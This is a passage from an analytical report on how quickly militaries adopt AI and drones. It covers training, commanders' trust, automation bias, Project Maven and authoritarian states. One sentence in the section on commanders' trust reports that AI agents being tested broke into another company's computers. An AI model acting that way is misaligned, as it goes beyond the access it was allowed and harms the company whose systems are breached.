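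The Army kept the pairing until 2025 and spent millions of working hours and hundreds of millions of dollars on it. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the idea. It was still publishing papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end. Steckler's account comes from a critical insider and is supported by a few interviews, but it is hard to see why units would leave the drones behind if the pairing worked.

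The Army never fully adopted the pairing of helicopters with Shadow drones, and writing manuals faster would only have described the failed idea sooner. An AI reading the units' reports might not have noticed the failure either, because officers who reported success were promoted. Flight records showing how often the Shadows stayed on the ground would have been better evidence. If the Army had acted on them in 2016, it would have avoided nine years of wasted effort, though it would still have needed a better idea. A drone that flew itself and needed little attention from the crew might have fixed the workload problem, but the Army would still have had to stop treating drones as support for helicopters.

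### Autonomous Warfare Command

The Pentagon is now trying to reorganise around drones much faster. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters with some of the powers of a military service. He gave a team called Project Agincourt a year to prepare it (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*) and promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*).

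The team's leaders are Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. Their memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained, sets these dates:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the force and direct the services on robotics careers |
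| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the command's powers |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Reach initial operational capability |

The Pentagon set up US Space Command in August 2019, and declared initial capability two years later and full capability in December 2023. By contrast, Autonomous Warfare Command is supposed to reach initial capability on the date first announced for its creation.

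Congress could delay the new command. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs legislation, while the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), thinks the president can create one and notify Congress within 60 days. The four-star commander would need Senate confirmation in any case, and the planned buying powers may need a new law. A Senate committee proposed a similar command in June (Novelly, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*, 2026), but Senate Democrats blocked the chamber's defence bill in July in protest at the war with Iran. By December, support for the command in the defence bill looked tenuous, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate his existing powers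 if Congress didn't act.

Funding is also uncertain, because the administration put $54 billion for the group meant to help launch the command into a separate spending bill that may not pass. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project* also reports doubts about the design. John Ferrari, a retired general, said that none of the officials presenting the plan knew how to build such a command. Mark Cancian of CSIS said that combatant commands normally operate forces rather than buy equipment, and that taking drone operations away from the units that need them would be a very bad idea. The Shadow's move from infantry brigades to aviation squadrons supports his concern.

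The plan combines the civilian pressure Posen describes with the new careers Rosen describes. The pressure can produce a headquarters by October 2027, but the first officers in the new careers won't reach senior rank for decades unless the services promote them early or let experienced officers transfer in. If the command opens on time, Hegseth's orders will explain more of the speed than AI does. The number of brigades that have reorganised around drones by 2028 or 2029, and whether they deploy with those drones, would be a better sign of adoption than the command's opening.

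## Training personnel

Once a force has a manual for a new weapon and a unit to use it, it has to train people to operate, repair and command it. The force can shorten this training by teaching the same skills faster, or by building a weapon that takes less skill to use. Much of the evidence on faster teaching comes from American military schools and predates today's AI. Ukraine's drones are a better test of whether AI can reduce the skill a weapon needs.

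### The Navy's Digital Tutor

In 2012 the US Navy tested whether software could turn recruits into expert computer technicians in 16 weeks. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's more speculative research, had paid for the software, called the Digital Tutor. Its developers had experts teach sailors one to one, then designed it to copy their teaching. It gave sailors problems on the computer systems that ships use, made them explain their answers, and rarely told them the right answer.

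In *Accelerating Development of Expertise*, Fletcher and Morrison (2014) evaluated the tutor on behalf of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. They compared 12 of the tutor's graduates with 12 graduates of a 35-week classroom course and 12 technicians who averaged 9.6 years' experience and whom supervisors and peers considered the best in port. Teams of three spent two and a half days fixing faults based on problems that ships' own technicians had failed to solve.

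The table gives the results as effect sizes, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call an effect above 0.8 large. A minus sign means the tutor's graduates did worse.

| Test | Against experienced technicians | Against classroom graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing faults | 4.19 | 7.98 |
| Written knowledge | 3.11 | 3.54 |
| Designing a network | 0.74 (not significant) | 1.52 |
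| Security exercise | −0.97 (not significant) | −0.03 (not significant) |

The gap in fault-fixing scores was very large, but its exact size is uncertain because each group had only four teams. Aptitude doesn't explain the gap, since the classroom students had slightly higher aptitude scores. The security result was weak because the Navy recalled the main security expert early in the project and his substitutes mostly lectured, which left the software no good teaching to copy. Training software for a new weapon would have the same problem in every subject, because nobody would yet be an expert in using the weapon.

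The time saved depends on the comparison. The Digital Tutor was 2.2 times as fast as the 35-week course, but it took six weeks longer than the Navy's standard entry course, which sailors finished in about ten. Comparing its 16 weeks with 9.6 years gives a factor of about 31, but using that factor to estimate the adoption lag would be misleading because units don't wait a decade for expert technicians before using new equipment. The tutor also wasn't designed to let students finish early, and gave quick learners harder problems instead. Where courses do let students leave when they are ready, Fletcher and Morrison put the saving at up to a third of the time, a speed-up factor of up to 1.5.

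The tutor took about three years to build, counting from the first trial with human teachers, longer than the whole training stage for many weapons. Modern language models could probably shorten this a great deal. The tutor also needed Navy instructors, who supervised the six hours of daily software lessons and then led a two-hour study hall for about five sailors at a time. Wider use came slowly. *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise* (Fletcher, 2017) reports that a workshop agreed five years after the trial that the technology was ready for "wider and more routine use".

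### Pilot Training Next

In 2018 the US Air Force tried a faster way to train pilots. Its Pilot Training Next program gave trainees virtual reality headsets and software that tracked their flying, and let each move at their own pace. Thirteen of the first 20 students graduated after about six months, roughly half the usual time.

Self-pacing made Pilot Training Next hard to run. Its staff couldn't predict when students would be ready and planned fixed milestones for the next class, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot Training Next cadre discuss lessons learned, way forward*. An air force has to book aircraft, instructors and places on the next course months ahead, so a student who finishes early may have to wait.

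The Air Force then carried some of these ideas into its main course. As of August 2023, it had kept the virtual reality and some of the self-pacing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Undergraduate Pilot Training 2.5 Is Now Just UPT After Being Fully Implemented*. Critics had feared a cut in flying hours, but officials said they had added hours. Students also received their wings after training on the first aircraft, instead of four to six months later, when they finished advanced training. This change shortened the time to wings but did not make pilots ready for a squadron sooner, so comparing old and new graduation dates would exaggerate the gain.

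Major General Clark Quinn, who ran the Air Force's flying training, thought a full assessment would take about five years. The service redesigned the course again before then. It moved basic flying lessons, which students take before military pilot training, to civilian schools, and it wants students to finish them in 139 days with about 110 flying hours. Aviation Week reports good early results and a plan to put all training on the new system by 2027. Even so, Air Education and Training Command's *Boosting readiness* (2025) calls the goal of 1,500 new pilots a year "a persistent struggle". The six-month figure is a poor guide to what a whole air force could achieve, because a system that trains well over a thousand pilots a year can't borrow the best instructors and spare aircraft as a class of 20 can.

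### Trials of AI tutors

Newer evidence comes from randomised trials with civilian students. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Greg Kestin and colleagues gave 194 Harvard physics students one lesson with a tutor built on GPT-4 and another in class. The students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in a median of 49 minutes instead of 60. That is a speed-up of only 1.2 in time alone, though a course could use the extra learning to reduce the number of lessons. The researchers wrote out the correct solutions for the tutor in advance, so it also depended on experts.

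A badly designed AI tutor can harm learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand Turkish school pupils either an ordinary chatbot, a version that offered hints, or neither. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice sessions than pupils with neither, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. The version with hints avoided most of this harm. For soldiers, the exam result matters more, because they may have to work without AI if the network fails or the enemy jams it. A unit that tested its trainees only with AI help could declare them ready too early.

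Both trials used models that are now several generations old, and a current model might teach much better. But neither trial tested hands-on skills, and learning to land a damaged aircraft is very different from studying physics for an hour.

Armed forces can also save time by starting training before the equipment arrives. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine is fielding more drone-hunters than ever* that in August 2026 the makers of a free Ukrainian drone simulator added two interceptor drones, the P1-SUN and the Bullet, so that operators could practise with them in advance. If a four-week simulator course starts at the same time as a six-week delivery period, the course does not delay adoption.

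### Thirty minutes or three months

Joshi reports that AI guidance gives drone pilots a hit rate above 80% after about 30 minutes' training. Ukrainian soldiers told Steckler that a pilot normally needs roughly three months to become minimally effective, which is about 500 hours of full-time work. If the 30 minutes replaced a pilot's whole course, training would be around 1,000 times faster.

But the two figures describe different skills. The 30 minutes cover hitting a target once the drone is close to it. A pilot also has to launch the drone, find the enemy, avoid jamming and friendly aircraft, and stay alive. Steckler cites a CSIS finding that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, which supports Joshi. But Steckler adds that the strikes are still not very precise.

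*Teaching the humans in the loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026), which draws on interviews in Ukraine in 2025, describes the longer path to becoming a drone pilot. Recruits do 51 days of basic training, and those chosen to fly drones then spend about five weeks at a training centre. Units add their own courses, which last three to four weeks in the 1st Azov Corps, one of the country's leading drone users. Together, these stages take about three and a half months. New pilots then shadow crews at the front, which the official in charge of this step considers the most important part of the training.

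If AI guidance made both drone courses unnecessary, a recruit would still need 51 days of basic training, so they would reach the front only a little over twice as fast. A soldier who had already finished basic training would save a larger share of the time. Other estimates of training time depend on the endpoint they use. Kyiv Post's *So Where Does Ukraine Get So Many ‘Ace’ Drone Pilots From?* says that novices become competent in one to two months, while the Atlantic Council says that training an effective pilot can take at least three months.

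Steckler reports that Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, because people still outperform fully autonomous drones. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence gives a much lower figure of more than 5,000 operators trained that year through state and private schools. The ministry may be counting only approved schools and leaving out the courses that brigades run themselves. Both figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that half an hour of instruction is enough.

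Matlack and Gill repeatedly heard from people in the drone business that the pilot accounts for about 80% of a mission's success. They don't explain how anyone measured this, and many of the people they interviewed run training courses or include training when they sell drones. The figure is also hard to reconcile with Joshi's, since guidance software that lets average pilots outperform elite ones must make skill less important for at least one part of the mission.

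### What AI leaves to do

Instructors are scarce even in Ukraine, which has more experience of drone warfare than any of its allies. Its army raised the number of authorised instructor posts by 13%, according to ArmyInform's *The authorized number of instructors increased by 13%* (2026), but its commander, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, still wanted more people with combat experience. Good instructors also have to keep learning. At one centre that Matlack and Gill visited, instructors practise with experienced operators two or three days a month.

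Lessons also go out of date. Matlack and Gill expect a drone made today to be vulnerable to new countermeasures within six months. A pilot who spent three months learning that model alone would therefore miss half its useful life. At least 200 types of unmanned system are used on the battlefield, so Ukraine teaches pilots to adapt rather than to master one machine. An AI tutor could update its lessons overnight if crews at the front reported what had changed.

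Some of the delay in training comes from waiting for a course to start. The US Army runs its three-week course on small attack drones six times a year. A soldier who needs the course at a random time waits a little over four weeks on average, so waiting and training together take about seven weeks. Halving the length of the course would make this process only 1.3 times as fast, while an AI tutor available every day could remove most of the wait. Soldiers would still need practice drones they can crash, an instructor to correct them, and somewhere to fly.

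Maintainers may gain more from AI tutors than pilots do, because much of their work is finding faults, a skill the Digital Tutor taught well. Fletcher and Morrison also cite Sherlock, an older tutor for Air Force technicians who repaired electronic equipment. Between 20 and 25 hours with it improved their handling of rare, difficult faults about as much as four years on the job. Both tutors covered equipment whose faults experts already understood, so tutors for a new weapon would have less material to draw on.

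Recruiting is another limit. Manufacturers told Matlack and Gill that the average Ukrainian recruit has few technical skills, and drone units everywhere compete with private employers for people who have them. Better teaching could widen the pool of people who can be trained. Reading ability explained about a quarter of the variation in knowledge scores among the Navy's classroom students but almost none among those taught by the Digital Tutor. General aptitude still mattered in both groups, and with 12 sailors in each, the difference in how much reading ability mattered could be partly luck. The robotics careers that the Pentagon wants for its planned Autonomous Warfare Command might help keep people once they are trained.

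Finally, individuals have to practise as a unit. A drone crew must learn to share airspace with artillery and helicopters, and its commander must learn when to rely on it. These exercises need many people in the same place at the same time, and commanders build much of their trust in a weapon during them.

### Learning to fly the F-16

Training can take a long time even when the students are already good. Ukraine sent some of its best pilots to train on the F-16, which had decades of manuals, simulators and experienced foreign instructors. The first jets still didn't arrive until August 2024, 15 months after the United States agreed to the transfer, and Ukraine needed several more months to fly them consistently.

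Training took only part of the 15 months. Governments also had to find aircraft to donate, and Ukraine had to prepare bases and ground crews. Some pilots needed English lessons before they could start. Suppose English and ground school took five months and AI made them twice as fast. If a shortage of trained pilots was delaying the transfer, the jets could have arrived two and a half months sooner, making the transfer 1.2 times as fast. AI would have saved no time if pilots were already waiting for jets.

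### Estimating the saving

The ten-year programme allows 18 months for doctrine, training and acceptance by units. The table allots 12 of those months to training and divides them among five steps. All the figures are assumptions. In the cautious case, AI writes course material and speeds up teaching about as much as the Harvard tutor did. In the ambitious case, self-paced lessons cut the time for individual courses by a third, and a simpler weapon halves the remaining time.

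| Step | Today | Cautious | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing courses and building simulators | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Training the first instructors | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Courses for operators and maintainers | 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Live practice | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Unit exercises | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Total | 12 | 10 | 5.5 |

Training then goes 1.2 to 2.2 times faster. Given the Air Force's experience, the lower figure seems more likely for aircraft, where flying hours and instructors limit the pace. A higher figure is plausible for software that works inside a tool people already use, and for weapons designed to be easy to operate.

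Even if AI wrote and taught every course instantly, the ambitious case would still need four months to train instructors, practise with the real weapon and exercise as a unit. About four months is therefore a reasonable minimum for a complicated weapon in peacetime. A crew adding AI guidance to a drone it already flies would probably need at least a few days of practice. A soldier new to drones might need two weeks, close to the longest of the Marine Corps' current drone courses, which last two to fifteen days. An army that has to recruit its operators first would also need time for basic training.

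## Commanders' trust

After a unit has finished its exercises with a new weapon, its commander may still be unwilling to rely on it in battle. Trust in an AI system is the expectation that it will do its job. Reliance is behaviour, such as acting on the system's advice or letting it steer unsupervised. Trust is well calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. For example, a commander's trust is well calibrated if they expect a drone to find its target nine times in ten and it succeeds about that often.

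Commanders don't always rely on the systems they trust, or trust the ones they rely on. A commander may trust a system that the rules forbid, or use one she doubts because her general wants to see it used. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, calls it a serious problem that officers can approve AI-enhanced weapons they don't trust. If users distrust an approved weapon, they may leave it behind when they deploy, as some Apache units did with their Shadow drones. The adoption lag therefore ends only when units rely on a system and have good reason to.

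### Does trust need time?

A strong claim about military trust is that it grows only with experience, so better AI can't shorten the wait. The warship captain who put off an AI-based update that was ready to install during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis seems to support this. Steckler, who heard about the case from one unnamed defence official, blames a lack of doctrine and training. But the captain may have been right to wait, because the crew knew how the old software behaved and a combat zone is a bad place to discover new faults. Nobody has published how reliable the update was, so it's unclear whether the captain trusted it too little or the right amount.

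Senior commanders are cautious too. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that troops "have to be very careful" about bringing AI into the use of lethal force, AP reported in June 2026. He can imagine AI deciding which targets to hit, but not until people are confident that it will strike only where they intend. A month later, AI agents being tested broke into another company's computers, which gave commanders another argument for caution.

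Commanders also answer for what their weapons do. If a captain installs an update and the ship then shoots down a friendly aircraft, investigators will ask why the captain installed it. If the captain keeps the old software and it misses a missile, few people will ever know that the new version would have stopped it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research finding that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. Better software makes disasters rarer, but captains still answer for them, so they would probably remain somewhat reluctant to install updates even if AI improved greatly.

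Even if trust needs experience, experience depends on how often people use a system as well as how long they have had it. An analyst who checks 100 AI-labelled images a day may learn more about the software in a week than an air-defence crew learns in a deployment. If a crew wants to see 200 engagements before it relies on new software and can practise ten a week, it needs 20 weeks. A simulator that runs 50 a week, with AI writing the scenarios, would cut that to four weeks if the scenarios are realistic.

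One crew's experience is also a poor guide to reliability. A system that fails once in ten uses has a 12% chance of getting through its first 20 without a failure, while a system that fails once in 100 uses has an 18% chance of failing at least once in its first 20. A crew could trust the worse system and reject the better one. Records from every unit that uses the software, together with formal test results, would be a better basis for trust than one crew's memories, and AI could compile those records quickly.

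### Project Maven

The main case against the strong claim is Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, which began in 2017. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's part in it, and Google didn't renew its contract. That opposition came from engineers, and there is less public evidence of what commanders thought of Maven at the time.

Commanders now use AI heavily. Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, who said that software for recognising objects in images raised the number of targets processed from under 100 a day to 1,000. The official said that adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000 a day. Kahn and colleagues cite a finding that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000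 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Maven took about nine years to get this far, which fits the idea that trust takes time. But Claude, which DoD began using in March 2025, became part of Maven's work in well under two years. Analysts who already trusted the platform seem to have extended some of that trust to its new component. Maven's output is also easier to check than a missile defence system's, because an analyst can often compare a proposed target with the image behind it, while an air-defence crew may have seconds to accept or reject its software's recommendation. Commanders will probably accept AI faster where their staff can check its work.

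The 5,000 figure measures how much the system can process, not how much commanders trust it. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Commanders may have rejected many of the other proposals or lacked the aircraft and munitions to strike them, and the number of targets processed doesn't show which.

Some people start relying on AI without waiting for approval. DoD employees used DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, on military computers for days in early 2025, according to *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025). Stiles and Netessine also found that people rated generative AI's value high in intelligence, logistics and administration but only moderate in command and combat roles. An estimate based on how quickly office staff adopted a chatbot would therefore be too optimistic for commanders.

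### What officers say they trust

For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The services choose many of their future generals and admirals from these colleges. He asked the officers to imagine a large war against an equal opponent and to rate their trust in nine versions of a fictional AI-enabled technology, whose features he varied at random. The table shows how much the average rating changed with each feature, after he converted the ratings from a five-point scale to a scale from 0 to 1.

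| Feature | Change | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | From 0–2 to the highest level | −0.31 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 |
| Autonomy | From some human control to none | −0.09 |
| Contribution to the mission | From medium to high | +0.05 |
| Which other country uses it | From Saudi Arabia to a rival or an ally | No clear effect |

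These results count against the strong claim, because the officers trusted some versions of the technology more than others despite having no experience of it. Better AI could earn more trust by hitting the right targets and killing fewer civilians. But the officers risked nothing by rating a fictional weapon highly, and a captain under missile attack might behave very differently. The sample was also small. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* reports nearly 100 usable responses and calls the group a convenience sample, meaning it doesn't represent the US military as a whole.

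The officers' trust in the technology didn't rise when a rival had it too, although people often expect competition with China to speed up acceptance. Some officers trusted it less, and one pointed out that China might already have developed ways to counter it. Competition could still speed up adoption by making politicians and generals order units to use AI, as front-line pressure did with small drones in Ukraine. This would increase reliance without necessarily increasing trust. Visible results seem to build trust more than competition does, though in the survey officers gave far more weight to avoiding civilian deaths than to a larger contribution to the mission.

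Younger people may be easier to persuade. In November 2023 Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 students training to become officers at American universities. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept less accurate AI, especially when it contributed most to the mission. A force led by these students might adopt AI faster but might also tolerate more mistakes.

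### What people do with AI advice

Surveys of trust can't show whether people will follow bad advice. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies, and algorithm aversion means rejecting its advice even when it should be followed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a second opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers made that opinion right or wrong at random.

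People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short AI course for every soldier could increase over-reliance before longer training reduced it. But the study compared different people at one time rather than following them as they learned. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right.

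In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. The researchers estimate that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

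The gap may come from military education or from other differences between the groups. Cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. The adjustment for practice scores may not remove all of that advantage. Cadets also took part three years after the public, when AI tools were far more common. No participant was accountable for shooting down the wrong aircraft.

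Cadets also changed their answers more often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as extensively tested and trained (8.5% of the time) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). For the public, the figures were almost identical, at 11.7% and 11.4%. This suggests that people with the right training can use evidence from testers in place of their own experience, which would shorten the wait for trust. However, the adviser described as tested was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were trusting the description. In a real force, good test evidence would help such people judge how much to trust an adviser, but an unjustified claim of thorough testing could mislead them.

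The study's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. By its count, cadets and the public each rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all the easier rounds. If the AI was right about half the time, both groups would have rejected about 90% of its correct advice. The count probably includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and who had nothing to change. It is still unclear whether cadets are less averse to good advice than the public.

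### Approving by habit

People have died both when crews trusted automated systems too little and when they trusted them too much. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the airliner as civilian but the crew rejected the identification. In 2003 two accidents involving Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the system's automated tracking and identification failed, and its crews were used to leaving it on automatic settings.

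Better AI could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An analyst who has seen 500 good recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use it and over-rely on it, more than from the technology itself.

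In usage figures, approving by habit looks like successful adoption. Imagine two units that each receive 1,000 AI recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| | Unit that checks | Unit that approves by habit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 950 | 950 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 40 | 3 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 10 | 47 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 10 | 47 |

Both units have an approval rate of 95%, but one approves nearly five times as many mistakes. The unit that approves by habit is also faster, so an evaluator who looked only at approval rates and speed would rate it higher.

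The simplest way to tell them apart is to add known errors to the recommendations during exercises and count how many each unit catches. Airport security managers similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans. Evaluators can also ask analysts to record their own answer before they see the AI's, as the aircraft experiments did. When an armed force replaces one AI model with another, careful users should reject more recommendations in the areas where the new model is weaker. Users whose rejections don't change at all may not be checking.

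None of these checks would catch a target that the AI missed and nobody looked for. To find such targets, evaluators would need to have people search a sample of images without AI, then compare their findings with the AI's.

Haste can also come from rules rather than habit. Early reports said that Israeli operators in Gaza had only seconds to check targets proposed by Lavender, an AI system. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected a confidence level its commanders had agreed to accept. If a unit's rules tell analysts to approve anything the AI rates above a certain score, retraining the analysts won't help, and an evaluator should ask whether that cutoff is justified. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends changing training, system design and organisational processes to reduce automation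 bias.

### How long acceptance takes

The training estimate left six months of the ten-year programme for doctrine and for acceptance by units. If acceptance takes three of those months today, a cautious estimate is that AI saves none of them, because commanders still want to see the weapon work with their own crews. In an ambitious case, realistic simulators and shared records cut the wait to one month. Software might need only a week or two if staff can easily check its output. A weapon might take longer than three months, however good its AI is, if crews rarely fire it and its mistakes could end a commander's career.

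Frequent updates could cancel much of the time saved, as they could in testing and legal review. If a model were replaced every 30 days, a crew that needed four weeks to learn where it makes mistakes would understand it for only about two days before the next version arrived, unless most of what the crew had learned still applied.

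## Authoritarian and democratic states compared

The durations in the ten-year programme are for the United States, and some of them would be different for China or Russia. Many people assume that all of them would be shorter, because a dictator can order what a president has to negotiate. Horowitz worries that China might reach an AI capability later than the United States but adopt it sooner, partly because Congress and the American bureaucracy work slowly. The assumption that dictatorships are faster is most plausible for building factories and getting approvals, and least plausible for the final stage, when units have to find out what a new weapon does badly and tell their superiors.

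### Fewer people who can say no

Xi Jinping, China's leader, chairs the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China's parliament cannot withhold his weapons budget, and its courts cannot overrule him. Google refused military work over Project Maven, and Anthropic set limits on military use of Claude. Chinese companies have little freedom to do either, and one that turned the PLA down would risk losing much more than a contract.

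Legal review is probably lighter in China and Russia too, because neither country has an independent press or legislature that could demand to see a review. Their legal obligations are no lighter, since both have joined Additional Protocol I and, unlike the United States, are bound by Article 36. Lighter review would save little time, because approval takes only six months of the ten-year programme.

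China's factories could save more time than American ones because Chinese drone makers can buy cheap motors and batteries at home. US rules restrict the use of these Chinese parts in American weapons. The Chinese state also steers civilian technology towards the armed forces through its policy of military-civil fusion. *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the People's Liberation Army drawing on civilian universities and private companies in this way.

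Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published for suppliers in 2023 and 2024. Many gave the supplier only three to six months to finish. Most budgets were small, none of the requests was for a major weapon, and the researchers think many were for prototypes. They also stress that the requests don't show whether anything worked or whether units adopted it. The three to six months therefore covers only one early step and isn't comparable to the 11 years of a large American programme. Many requests also barred companies less than three years old, which excludes some of the start-ups most likely to have new ideas.

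Fighter aircraft allow a rough comparison of whole programmes in peacetime. China's J-20 first flew in January 2011, and the defence ministry announced in September 2017 that it had entered service, less than seven years later. The American F-22 took just over eight years from the first flight of its development model in 1997 to initial operational capability in 2005. Russia's Su-57 first flew in January 2010, and the air force received its first production jet in December 2020, nearly 11 years later. By these dates, China was about 1.2 times as fast as the United States, and Russia was slower than both. China's lead would be much larger if the F-22's time were counted from its 1990 prototype. But the J-20 entered service with a stopgap engine, and the announcement is weak evidence of how well squadrons could use the aircraft.

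### Why a leader might want a weaker army

In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge explains why some authoritarian armies fight well and others badly. An army able to defeat a foreign enemy is also better able to overthrow its own government, so a leader who fears a coup more than an invasion may weaken the army on purpose.

Talmadge's *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (2016) describes four practices leaders use to do this. The last column of the table applies her argument to adoption, which she doesn't discuss.

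| Practice | Army built to win wars | Army built to prevent coups | Likely effect on a new weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Rewards competence | Rewards loyalty and holds back officers who win battles | Fewer able officers to champion it |
| Training | Frequent, realistic and large-scale | Restricted, with limits on live fire and on units practising together | Units discover faults late |
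| Command | Officers in the field make decisions | Headquarters decides even small matters and rotates officers often | Units can't adapt their tactics to it |
| Information | Officers share news upwards and sideways | Officers avoid talking to each other or reporting bad news | Failures stay hidden |

Talmadge doesn't expect every dictatorship to behave like this. She thinks leaders fear coups most where one man dominates weak institutions, where soldiers already rule, or where coups have happened before. A single-party state with strong institutions can be as safe from coups as a stable democracy, and she suggests that China's victories in Korea in 1950 and against India in 1962 fit this view. A leader's practices can also change, as Stalin's did. He used coup-prevention practices in his army from 1937 to 1941, and loosened them as Nazi Germany became the greater threat to his rule. Practices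 can also differ between units of the same army, so a leader might let drone units on a distant border train properly while restricting the troops around the capital.

Her main test in the article compares North and South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Both were authoritarian, but the North's practices came close to those of an army built to win wars. The theory was meant to explain how armies organise themselves for battle, so it can suggest which stage of adoption will take longer but not by how many months. Democracies also hide failures, as the US Army did with its pairing of Apaches and Shadow drones, but a retired American officer can publish an account of the failure.

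### Xi's purge

China used to look like a safe single-party state in Talmadge's sense, but Xi's removal of his senior officers makes that less certain. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the commission's vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, its chief of joint staff. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, calls them the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so such officers are hard to replace.

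Lim wrote in August that Xi could refill the commission at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee. The committee met in October and confirmed 33 expulsions, but only two of the commission's seven seats are still filled, according to Mann (2026), in *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers*. Sixteen of those expelled were military men, including the former head of the commission's training department and a former deputy head of its science and technology commission, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026). Both offices help get new technology into use.

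The purge also reached industry. The Tribune's *CCP expels 33 Central Committee members as Xi Jinping's purge deepens* names former heads of state missile, shipbuilding and nuclear companies, and a senior official responsible for military-civil fusion. The article relays a report by the Epoch Times, an outlet hostile to the party. State direction of industry is less of an advantage if the party keeps removing the people who carry it out.

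Purges could lengthen the adoption lag because acting commanders may put off risky decisions and frightened officers may report that a weapon works when it doesn't. The leadership seems to know about the false reporting. Lim notes that new disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

Lim reports that another China specialist, Joel Wuthnow, considers the disruption from the purge temporary. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) describes newly promoted generals taking over key commands, though acting or unconfirmed officers seem to hold many other posts. If some of the dismissed officers were taking bribes to accept bad equipment, adoption might go faster without them. Nobody outside China has published how long a PLA unit takes to master a new system, either before or since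 the purge.

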